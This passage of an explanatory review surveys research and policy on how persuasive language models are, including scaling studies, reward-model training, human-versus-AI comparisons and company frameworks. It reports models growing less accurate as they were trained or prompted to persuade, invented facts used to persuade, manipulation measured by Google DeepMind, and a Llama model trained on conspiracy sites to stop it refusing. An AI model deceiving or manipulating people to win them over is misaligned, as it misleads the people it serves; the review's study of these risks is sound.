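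The formula assumes that true and false claims are equally persuasive, which may be wrong. The degree to which it is easier to persuade people of true claims than of false ones is called the truth advantage. If true claims move people by t points and false ones by f, the net move is:

q × t − (1 − q) × f

Suppose true claims move people by 10 points and false ones by 5. Even if only 40% of persuasion favours the truth, people end up one point closer to it on average (4 − 3 = +1). If the two effects are reversed, people end up one point further from the truth even when 60% of persuasion favours it (3 − 4 = −1). Stafford's optimism depends on something like the first case, in which persuaders are more effective when the facts support them.

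A further assumption is that q stays the same when e rises. Training a model to persuade might lower its accuracy, and Stafford notes that the more persuasive models in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues tended to be less accurate. If e doubled from 10 to 20 while q fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the net move would drop from +6 to +4. The more persuasive model would still improve people's beliefs on balance, but by less than the model it replaced.

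The formula also leaves out things that matter. It doesn't cover questions that have no true answer, such as whether Claire should become a lawyer. It also doesn't account for autonomy or power, so a society in which one company told everyone what to think would get a perfect score if the company were always right.

### Four conditions

If we put these arguments together, persuasive ability seems to do little harm of its own when four conditions hold:

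1. The claims are true.
2. The listener can inspect the reasons.
3. The listener knows who is trying to persuade her and what interests they have.
4. The listener can hear rival views.

Claims need to be true because, as in the illustration, a more persuasive model does harm if it mostly supports falsehoods. But arguing dishonestly for a true conclusion can also do harm. McKenna discusses the philosopher Stephen John, who thinks it is sometimes acceptable for a climate scientist to give a policy-maker a falsely precise figure if the honest range would lead the policy-maker to ignore a well-established danger. McKenna objects that people who reject science often do so because they suspect scientists of hiding things. Even a small, well-meant dishonesty may confirm that suspicion and make it harder for them to believe the next true claim.

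Simon distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether the user can inspect the reasons given. A user can look up a figure if the chatbot names the survey behind it, but not if it says only that "studies show" something. She must also be able to understand the reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues count an argument in technical language that the listener cannot follow as a disguised form of manipulation. A chatbot can also make inspection impractical by giving too many reasons. A careful user might check one statistic after a ten-minute conversation, but she is unlikely to check thirty.

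Nobody can check everything, so people also judge an argument by its source, which requires knowing the source's interests. Levy's employees have a good reason to stay in the pension only if their employer is not exploiting them. Similarly, a patient has less reason to trust praise for a blood-pressure tablet if it comes from someone who earns a commission on each packet.

McKenna's *Sophistry on steroids?* discusses John Stuart Mill's case for rival views. Mill thought that someone who knows only her own side of a question does not know even that side well, because she cannot say why the other side is wrong. This is very demanding as a rule for every individual, and most of us hold many reasonable opinions that we could not defend against an expert. It is more convincing as a rule for a society, where at least somebody should understand each side. Rival views also protect against the selective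 use of facts, because an opponent can supply what one side left out.

A courtroom comes close to meeting all four conditions. Everyone knows which side each lawyer represents, witnesses must answer questions about their evidence, and the opposing lawyer can reply. The jury can therefore listen to very skilled persuaders without much danger, as long as the skill is not all on one side. The conditions also seem to support each other. A court cannot guarantee in advance that every statement is true, but the opposing lawyer has a reason to look for false ones and will catch some of them.

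Persuasion can meet all of these conditions and still wrong someone. Claire's father could make only true claims, be open about his reasons, let her know what he wants, and leave her free to consult a philosophy professor. He would still have put pressure on her at a bad time. The conditions are better at preventing deception than at protecting a person's freedom to think at her own pace.

### The critics' reply

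Critics can accept these conditions but point out that nobody has ensured that they hold. Ari Deller, in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. Greater persuasiveness would then increase the harm, because an unreliable adviser does little damage if nobody believes him and more as he becomes more convincing.

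Deller's forecast about persuasive power is open to doubt. Like Barnes, McKenna suspects that evolution has made people hard to persuade, whatever the technology. If so, there is a limit to how persuasive models can become. But the critics' argument does not depend on superhuman persuasion. A moderately persuasive model can do more harm than a weakly persuasive one if its claims are false or its users cannot check them.

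Conversations with a model are also harder to inspect than a false book, which remains available for critics to find. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, and that it can change a person's views over a long period in steps too small to notice. Human reviewers can read only a tiny part of what chatbots tell people.

McKenna's main worry is that language models could crowd out rival views. Public debate depends on what *Sophistry on steroids?* calls a marketplace of arguments, in which universities, newspapers and ordinary people supply reasons on different sides of a question. A person needs time to think of an argument and find an audience for it, but a language model can produce huge numbers of arguments within minutes. Only a few companies can afford to build a leading model, and they could decide which arguments people mostly hear. Even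 with good intentions and true claims, they could distort the debate by filling it with the arguments they happened to find convincing.

This reply partly supports the objection, because the danger comes from the number of arguments and who controls them rather than from persuasion itself. A model no more persuasive than an ordinary person could still crowd out other views by producing far more arguments. Limits on persuasive ability would not solve that problem, but more competition between models might help.

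McKenna also compares chatbots to the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught rhetoric for money and, by reputation, would argue for any conclusion. A chatbot will argue against eating meat or defend it just as readily, depending on what the user requests. Unlike human persuaders, who usually have to stand by what they say, it has nothing at stake. McKenna rightly takes this as a reason for distrust, but the same readiness gives users a quick way to hear the other side if they think to ask. A person who asks a chatbot for the best arguments against her own opinion comes closer to Mill's ideal than one who only reads a newspaper she agrees with.

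Any list of conditions also faces a political difficulty. Suppose that a health authority uses chatbots to persuade parents to accept a new vaccine, and needs more than 95% of people to take it. Supporters of the vaccine will think that the chatbots tell the truth and serve the public. Opponents will deny both, and may come to distrust the technology as well as the vaccine. McKenna expects such quarrels wherever people use persuasive AI on disputed subjects. The condition that claims be true cannot settle them, because the two sides disagree about what is true. The other conditions are somewhat more useful, since both sides could at least agree that the chatbot should say who runs it and should not hide the evidence about side effects.

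Defenders of persuasion might answer that developers should secure the conditions that make persuasion harmless and leave models' persuasive ability alone. They are right in principle, but a developer can measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it and cannot make sure that its users will later hear from the other side. This is a good reason to keep measuring the ability, even if it is harmless under the right conditions.

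### Where companies and lawmakers draw the line

The two largest developers with published rules on persuasion disagree about whether to track it as a risk. OpenAI originally listed it as one of four risk categories to track, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in its revised *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025. The framework now covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and its harms must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria.

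A persuasive chatbot is more likely to shift many opinions a little over several years than to injure thousands of people at once, and opponents have time to respond. But harm that builds slowly can still be large, and a test designed for weapons and cyberattacks may not detect it well.

OpenAI said that many of the problems with persuasion needed society-wide solutions, that it would keep studying how persuasive its models were, and that it would keep its ban on using them to manipulate political views. In effect, it stopped treating persuasiveness as a reason to hold back a model but continued to regulate its use, which is roughly what the objection recommends. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules.

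Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. He particularly objected that OpenAI had not kept persuasion even among its "research categories", a lower tier for dangers that it cannot yet measure or that do not meet its other criteria. His complaint seems fair, since the lower tier exists for uncertain cases and OpenAI planned to keep studying persuasion anyway.

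The position may change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, though for reasons of cybersecurity and control of its models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI has also revised its Model Spec, the published guidelines for how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the version of 29 October 2026 has five core values, including honesty and human agency, and that models should help users make their own decisions. That last requirement is a rule about process. OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully follow the new guidelines.

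Google took the opposite course in September 2025, when its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes part of the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes situations. The full definition, in the latest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), also requires that the change happen over interactions with the model and reasonably result in extra expected harm on a severe scale.

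A model therefore reaches Google's threshold only if it can manipulate people, change them substantially where the stakes are high, and make severe harm more likely, so being persuasive is not enough. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change a great deal. It also recognises that this kind of harm would develop more slowly than others and that society could defend itself, but it draws a different conclusion from OpenAI. Google continues to track the risk and takes the slower pace as a reason for less costly security around such models.

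To apply the threshold, Google has to measure manipulation separately from persuasion. Google DeepMind (2026) measures efficacy, which is how well a model's manipulation works, and propensity, which is how often the model attempts it. Its experiments test models with and without explicit instructions to steer participants. If a model manipulates people only when told to, the remedy is to put controls on users, but if it does so unasked, the model itself needs to change.

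Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act goes further than either company by banning some manipulative systems outright. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the ban from a 2023 draft, which covered systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applied only if the technique had the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique also had to lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision had to cause significant harm or be likely to.

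The draft ban thus required both a harm of process and a harm of outcome. It would not have covered a chatbot that gave honest reasons for a diet, even if the diet made the user ill. It also would not have covered a chatbot that lied to frighten a patient into taking a tablet he needed, as long as no significant harm was likely to follow, although many philosophers would say the chatbot had wronged him.

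## Experiments that compare weaker and stronger models

If language models become more persuasive as they become more capable, today's stronger models should already persuade people more than weaker ones do. Researchers can only check this by testing both on people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried using models as judges instead, but the models' scores did not match human readers' scores well, perhaps because models overrate arguments they wrote themselves.

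### Three generations of Claude

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which Anthropic published in April 2024, was an early comparison of models of different strength. The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as the ethics of space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each. Five Claude models from three generations wrote arguments of about 250 words for these 56 claims. Each of the 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again.

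Each generation was more persuasive than the one before. Among the larger models, Claude 3 Opus beat Claude 2, which beat Claude 1.3. Among the smaller, cheaper models, Claude 3 Haiku beat Claude Instant 1.2. The shifts in opinion were modest, since most participants kept their original rating or moved up one step on the rating scale.

Anthropic's experiment had no control group that rated the same claims twice without reading a real argument for them. As a check, Anthropic showed people arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly changed. This check would not detect participants who raised their rating of an opinion because they thought the researchers expected it, a possibility Anthropic acknowledged. But this effect would probably raise every model's score by a similar amount, so it does not explain the ranking.

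The ranking also does not show which of the changes between generations made the newer models more persuasive.

### Size on its own

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of model size in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. This is the finished version of *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, so the two papers count as one experiment. The researchers took 22 openly available models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters and trained each on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and good answers. This training was not aimed at persuasion. They added two commercial models of unknown size, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

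Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. In April and May 2024, each of 25,982 American adults read one message, or none if they were in the control group, and then gave their opinion on one issue.

A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points. Larger models did better, by 1.26 points for each unit on the natural logarithm of the number of parameters. Multiplying the parameters by ten adds about 2.3 units, so a tenfold larger model should gain:

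1.26 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 points

The largest models were less persuasive than the formula predicts. The researchers assumed that the commercial models had 300 billion parameters, a deliberately low guess. The formula predicts a gain of 4.7 points from 7 billion to 300 billion parameters, but Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion. A curve that flattens at the top fitted the data better. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be only 1.25 points more persuasive.

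These forecasts are uncertain. The flattening curve fitted only somewhat better than most of the alternatives, and the researchers had not preregistered the comparison. Under a power law, another common curve, future models would be up to 5 points more persuasive. The data stop at the largest models available in 2024, so they cannot show which curve is right.

The experiment gives better evidence about why size helped. Each message could earn one point for readable English, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the right side. Models that averaged two points or fewer had no estimated effect on readers, and persuasiveness rose steeply between average scores of 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers took this score into account, size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. A message's length, its readability and its share of moral or emotional words didn't reliably predict it either.

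The researchers point out that the score might be a proxy for some other quality that nobody measured. But their explanation fits an earlier study, described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), in which a model with 7 billion parameters was worse than larger ones at changing how persuasively it wrote when told to.

The commercial models already had full marks, so making them larger could not help them in this way. Researchers at Bocconi University conclude that governments may need to worry less about model size and more about how people use the models, for example in targeted messages or conversation.

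### Size in conversation

A strong model can do little with a 200-word message, because it cannot answer objections or supply facts that the reader asks for. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) tested whether model size matters more in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with participants across three British studies.

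The researchers measured the effect of size using 17 models without any special training in persuasion. The persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. This time the trend showed no clear sign of flattening, since a flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line.

The researchers put the persuasive effect of frontier models at 10.6 points. A model trained with more compute should therefore reach:

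With 10 times the compute: 10.6 + 1.59 ≈ 12.2 points

With 100 times the compute: 10.6 + (2 × 1.59) ≈ 13.8 points

The forecast depends on which models one uses to fit the trend line. The researchers gave some of the models identical training in ordinary conversation, and companies trained the others by their own methods. The table applies each group's estimate to the same starting point of 10.6.

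| Models behind the estimate | Gain per tenfold increase | Effect with 10 times the compute | Effect with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Trained alike by the researchers | 1.83 | 12.4 | 14.3 |
| Trained by companies | 0.32 | 10.9 | 11.2 |

The estimate for the companies' models is very uncertain, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so their true gain could be as large as that of the other models or below zero. But even on the most favourable estimate, a hundredfold increase in compute adds less than four points, and nobody knows how long investment could sustain growth on that scale.

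Differences in training mattered more than size among the frontier models. According to outside estimates, xAI's Grok-3 was trained with roughly 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o. Based on the trend across all 17 models, Grok-3 should have been about 1.7 points more persuasive, but it shifted people's views by 9.05 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted them by 11.76. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the March 2025 version, shifted them by 8.62.

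In a direct comparison, the newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, OpenAI would have needed about 160 times the compute to get the same gain by making the model larger.

### Training for persuasion

OpenAI does not publish how it trained the two versions, so the difference between them shows only that post-training can matter a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models for persuasion themselves, using two methods.

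First, the researchers trained models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, so that the models would imitate what had worked. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

The other method was to select among several draft replies. The researchers trained a separate "reward model" on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the participant. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would move the participant most. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two openly available Llama models, which had started at 7.3. The largest gain the researchers report from any post-training was 51%.

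With the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), Hackenburg says that developers can make "very small, widely-available models" as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so a large model chose among the replies that the small one wrote. To copy the method, a group without access to a large model would have to build its own reward model, and the researchers did not test how well a small one would work.

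Selecting among draft replies helped less with models that companies had already trained heavily, adding an average of 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. The researchers suspect that these models draft very similar replies, which leaves little to choose from. The gains from this kind of training may therefore shrink in frontier models too.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used human readers to test a longer sequence of training stages. They first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasive text. They then trained it on persuasive arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which trained the model on pairs of arguments to favour the more persuasive one.

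The 835 American participants each read texts on ten political questions. Some read texts by one of the three versions of the model, others read texts by GPT-4, and a control group read neutral texts. The models tailored their texts to each reader's profile.

| Source of the texts | Average shift on the study's scale |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
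| Llama after persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Llama after preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

In Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, training the model to imitate persuasive arguments clearly helped, while preference optimisation, which relies on comparing arguments, added almost nothing. This looks like the reverse of what Hackenburg and colleagues found, perhaps because the two teams started with different models. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models that could already hold an ordinary conversation, while Dalmiere and colleagues began the argument training with a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites. Training on good arguments may simply have repaired that model's writing. Dalmiere and colleagues cannot rule this out because they did not test the original Llama model on readers.

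Dalmiere and colleagues' result for GPT-4 is also odd, because much larger experiments found that models of its class do persuade people. The researchers did not preregister their study, and their data violated several assumptions of the planned analysis. The study is reasonable evidence that modest training can make a small model more persuasive, but weak evidence that such a model is more persuasive than GPT-4.

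### Instructions and personal data

Users can also make a model more persuasive by changing its instructions. In the *Science* experiments, models moved people by 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as they could. When the researchers told them to concentrate on facts and evidence, the effect rose to 10.60 points, or 27% more. Fitting arguments to a participant's moral values and "deep canvassing" (drawing out a person's views at length before arguing) both work for human campaigners, but they made the models less persuasive than the basic instruction did.

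Personalizing messages made models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions also trained them on details such as age, party and education. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. In an earlier study, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no significant difference between tailored and generic messages by GPT-4. The newer study was large enough to detect a small benefit that the earlier one could have missed.

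Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas in the *Science* study conversations were clearly more persuasive than written messages, by 52% for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their study was much larger. Its result therefore deserves more weight, though the two studies also differed in design.

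### More claims per conversation

The instruction to use facts seems to have worked partly by raising information density, the number of factual claims in a message or conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 with other instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the instructions, they found that each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasion. They estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions, and 75% among the models trained by companies.

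The researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the number of claims, so a model that made more claims may also have argued differently in other ways. Judging by their figures, something besides the number of claims also seems to matter. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of persuasion, but persuasion rose by 2.32 points. The reward model may have picked replies whose claims were better or more clearly stated.

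A model can supply many claims without knowing much about its listener. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion depends on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. They used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in a game about three policy proposals.

Suppose the persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A. The listener knows only some of the proposals' effects and starts out preferring C. She will switch to A if she learns one attractive fact about A and one unattractive fact about C, but if she learns all the effects, she will choose another proposal, B. A good persuader therefore asks what she knows and values, then tells her enough to make her choose A but not enough to make her choose B.

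In the first experiment, o3 and human persuaders each tried to persuade a computer program that strictly followed its assigned values and gave information only when asked. When the persuaders could see the program's information and values, o3 won 65% of games and humans won 22%. When they had to ask for these, o3 won only 6%, below the 10% that the researchers expected from chance, and humans won 29%.

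The other two experiments used human listeners. When o3 couldn't see what listeners knew and valued, it did much better with people than with the program. It persuaded 51% of people who played a part with assigned values and 43% of people who followed their own. Human persuaders persuaded 34% and 37%, but these differences could be due to chance. o3 asked very few questions and revealed about twice as many facts as the human persuaders. People may also have made its task easier by volunteering what they wanted, which the program never did.

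These results are rough. The researchers had to discard more than half of the games with human listeners, mostly because listeners' first choices did not fit their values. Only 43 and 23 games remained for o3 in the two conditions where it had to find out what people wanted. Still, o3 persuaded people without showing much understanding of them, which casts doubt on the role that understanding the listener plays in the argument that models will grow more persuasive.

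Understanding listeners' values better might still help future models persuade them. When o3 could see how listeners had answered survey questions about their own values, it persuaded 94% of them, though in only 18 games. A model that learned to ask listeners about their values might gain some of that advantage.

### Accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of what their models told people. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did.

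Among models that the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were more accurate. The companies' models did not follow this pattern. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the far smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released more than two years before GPT-4.5, had an error rate about 13 percentage points lower than GPT-4.5's.

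Training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, as the results from the *Science* study show:

| Change in training | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from August 2024 to March 2025 version | +3.50 points | −12.5 percentage points |
| Llama models with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.2 percentage points |
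| Llama models after imitation training | +0.26 points (could be chance) | +4.9 percentage points |

The instruction to use facts similarly lowered the share of claims that were accurate, from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The model also made many more claims, so participants heard more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. A conversation with 10 claims at 78% accuracy would contain about 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones, while a conversation with 25 claims at 62% accuracy would contain about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones.

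The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also brought no additional persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims may instead appear because a model that has to produce many factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

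In Anthropic's 2024 study, the most persuasive instruction let the model invent facts and sources. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but the two studies made different comparisons. Anthropic compared that instruction with others that asked for logic, rhetoric or a compelling case, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared invented facts with an instruction that already asked for plenty of evidence. Invented evidence may well persuade better than little evidence but no better than real evidence.

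The researchers also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best model, training, instructions and personal data. They used an algorithm to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, then measured their actual effect. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and moved people who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. The conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

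### Why the estimates of growth differ

The straight-line estimate from the single-message experiment is 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. That is steeper than the 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute found in conversation, even though the single-message experiment is known for its forecast that larger models would bring little gain. The units differ, but a tenfold increase in parameters also means a tenfold increase in compute if the amount of training text stays the same.

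A more likely reason is the choice of weak models. The smallest model in the message experiment had 70 million parameters, and the smallest in the conversation experiments had 500 million. Models this small often fail to write a coherent argument, so including them makes the early gains from size look large. Gains that come from becoming coherent are weak evidence of how much more persuasive a frontier model would become if it were larger.

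Stronger models may also have a greater advantage in conversation than in a short message. Every model in the message experiment wrote about 200 words, whereas a model in conversation can respond to what a participant types and keep adding facts. This could explain why persuasion levelled off with model size in the message experiment and not in the conversation experiment. However, no study has yet compared the same range of models in both formats.

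The steady rise in persuasiveness that Anthropic found across model generations is consistent with either result, because its newer models differed from the older ones in more than size. Later evidence also points to improvement between generations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that newer frontier models are more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier study found no detectable difference between older models and such advertisements. Differences in method between the two studies may account for part of the improvement.

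The same benchmark tested four companies' models on immigration and the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 were about equal, and Grok 4 was the least persuasive. The ranking was mostly the same on both issues, which suggests that the differences come from the models and not just the subject.

### Which kind of growth to expect

The evidence that models will become much more persuasive just by getting bigger is weak. Size helps most while a model is still learning to write a coherent argument, and frontier models passed that stage years ago. In conversation, the best estimate is that ten times the compute makes a model one or two points more persuasive.

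The claim that more capable models are more persuasive is better supported if "more capable" includes post-training and the ability to find and present relevant information. A change in OpenAI's post-training increased GPT-4o's persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in compute would be expected to. Nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive, so general progress might make models more persuasive even if no developer aims for it.

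This progress is uneven, however. Grok-3 was less persuasive than a smaller model, and the same training that made Llama much more persuasive barely helped frontier models. The largest study finished collecting data in May 2025, so its forecasts are based on models that are now old. Neither a model's size nor its release date reliably predicts how persuasive it is, so developers will have to test new models on people to find out.

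## Experiments that set models against human persuaders

Comparing two models doesn't show whether either persuades better than a person. Researchers need human opponents to test that, and the result depends heavily on who those people are and what the rules let them do. An online worker who writes one message for a small fee is easier to beat than a professional who has prepared for weeks.

### Early results: about level

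Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, began by comparing language models with amateur writers. The paper appeared in July 2025, but the experiments date from November and December 2022, so the models were GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the first experiment, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages in favour of a total ban on smoking in public places. Supporters of such a ban wrote another 50 from the same instructions, and the researchers promised $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive one. Participants read one of these messages, an AI message that another person had picked as the best of five, or a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing. The second experiment repeated this design with a ban on assault weapons.

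| Policy | AI message | Human message | AI message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.62 points | 3.36 points | 5.04 points |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 points | 2.35 points | 2.35 points |

The small differences between AI and human messages could easily be chance. A study with too few participants can miss a real difference, so the researchers also compared the two possibilities directly. The results were more than 20 times as likely if AI and human messages were equally persuasive as if they were not. Having a person pick the message added about one point on average, which could also be chance.

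In the second experiment, about 94% of the people who read an AI message thought a person had written it. Readers of the AI messages found the writer more logical, better informed and less angry than readers of the human messages did, but the human writers seemed to tell more vivid stories. In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025), Robb Willer, one of the researchers, said that effects this small would not "destabilize society". He was more worried that the AI messages had worked best on people who already agreed with them, which could deepen political divisions.

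A later model, GPT-4, also wrote messages that rivalled those of human persuasion experts in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), an experiment with 4,955 participants. But Jones and Bergen describe a 2024 evaluation of Google's Gemini models on four interactive tasks. Only one task included a human comparison, and the models were significantly less effective than people on it.

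### What the "64%" counts

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate live against either another participant or GPT-4. Participants first rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, for example that students should have to wear school uniforms. A computer then assigned each of them a side and an opponent. The ten-minute debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, after which participants rated the proposition again. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

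The researchers compared the odds that a participant agreed more with her opponent after the debate. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. The baseline was a debate with a human opponent who had no personal data about her.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval | Equivalent share of untied pairs |
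|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 55% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 46% |

Only the first result is clearly different from the baseline. Without personal data, GPT-4 did about as well as a person.

The last column shows where the widely reported 64% comes from. Imagine two participants with the same starting opinion, one of whom debates GPT-4 while the other debates a person. We then ask which of them ends up agreeing more with her opponent. Many such pairs would tie, because the scale has only five steps. The 64.4% applies only to pairs that do not tie, and it follows from the odds:

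1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

If 60 out of 100 pairs tied, for example, GPT-4 would come out ahead in about 26 and the person in about 14. The 64% is therefore GPT-4's share of the untied pairs, not of all its debates, and it doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. GPT-4's average lead over a human opponent was 0.36 of a step on the five-step scale. The interval is wide, corresponding to 56% to 72% of untied pairs. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, a press summary, gave the 64% without mentioning ties.

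The human opponents were also weak persuaders. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move away from their opponent's side and towards the one they had just argued for. Most human debaters were ordinary online workers arguing for a randomly assigned position. GPT-4 with personal data still did better when the researchers looked only at opponents who believed in their own side, but that sample was much smaller.

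Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew one of the article's main conclusions, that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it. After they fixed a calculation error, the difference was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07). The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat human opponents, but not that the data gave it the advantage. This fits the much larger comparisons between models, in which personalisation added less than a point.

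### The average of seven studies

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined studies that compared models directly with people. Seven studies published by 22 May 2025 met their criteria, including those by Bai and colleagues and Salvi and colleagues. Together they had 17,422 participants and gave 12 effect sizes. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each result to a common measure called Hedges' g:

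g ≈ (average for models − average for people) ÷ standard deviation

On average, models and people were about equally persuasive. The pooled g was 0.02 in favour of models, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. g expresses the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation were 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, models would lead by half a point, with an interval from 1.2 points behind to 2.3 points ahead.

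The results behind this average varied widely, and about 76% of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some wrote a single message and others held conversations, on subjects from vaccination to quiz answers. Some studies recorded changes of opinion, while others asked people how effective a message seemed.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format or the subject explained why results varied between studies. None did so reliably on its own, but together they explained 82% of the variation, and models did better in conversation than with single messages. The researchers warn that a calculation with so many factors and only 12 results can fit the data well by chance. Oddly, it also found that GPT-3 models did better relative to people than GPT-4 models did. The meta-analysis is a reasonable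 summary of the evidence up to early 2025, but it does not show how a newer model would do against a skilled human persuader.

### Champions, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited much stronger human persuaders for a study they first released in June 2026. The revised version of 9 November, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, covers four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In these, 295 human persuaders and several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tried to persuade 6,923 people.

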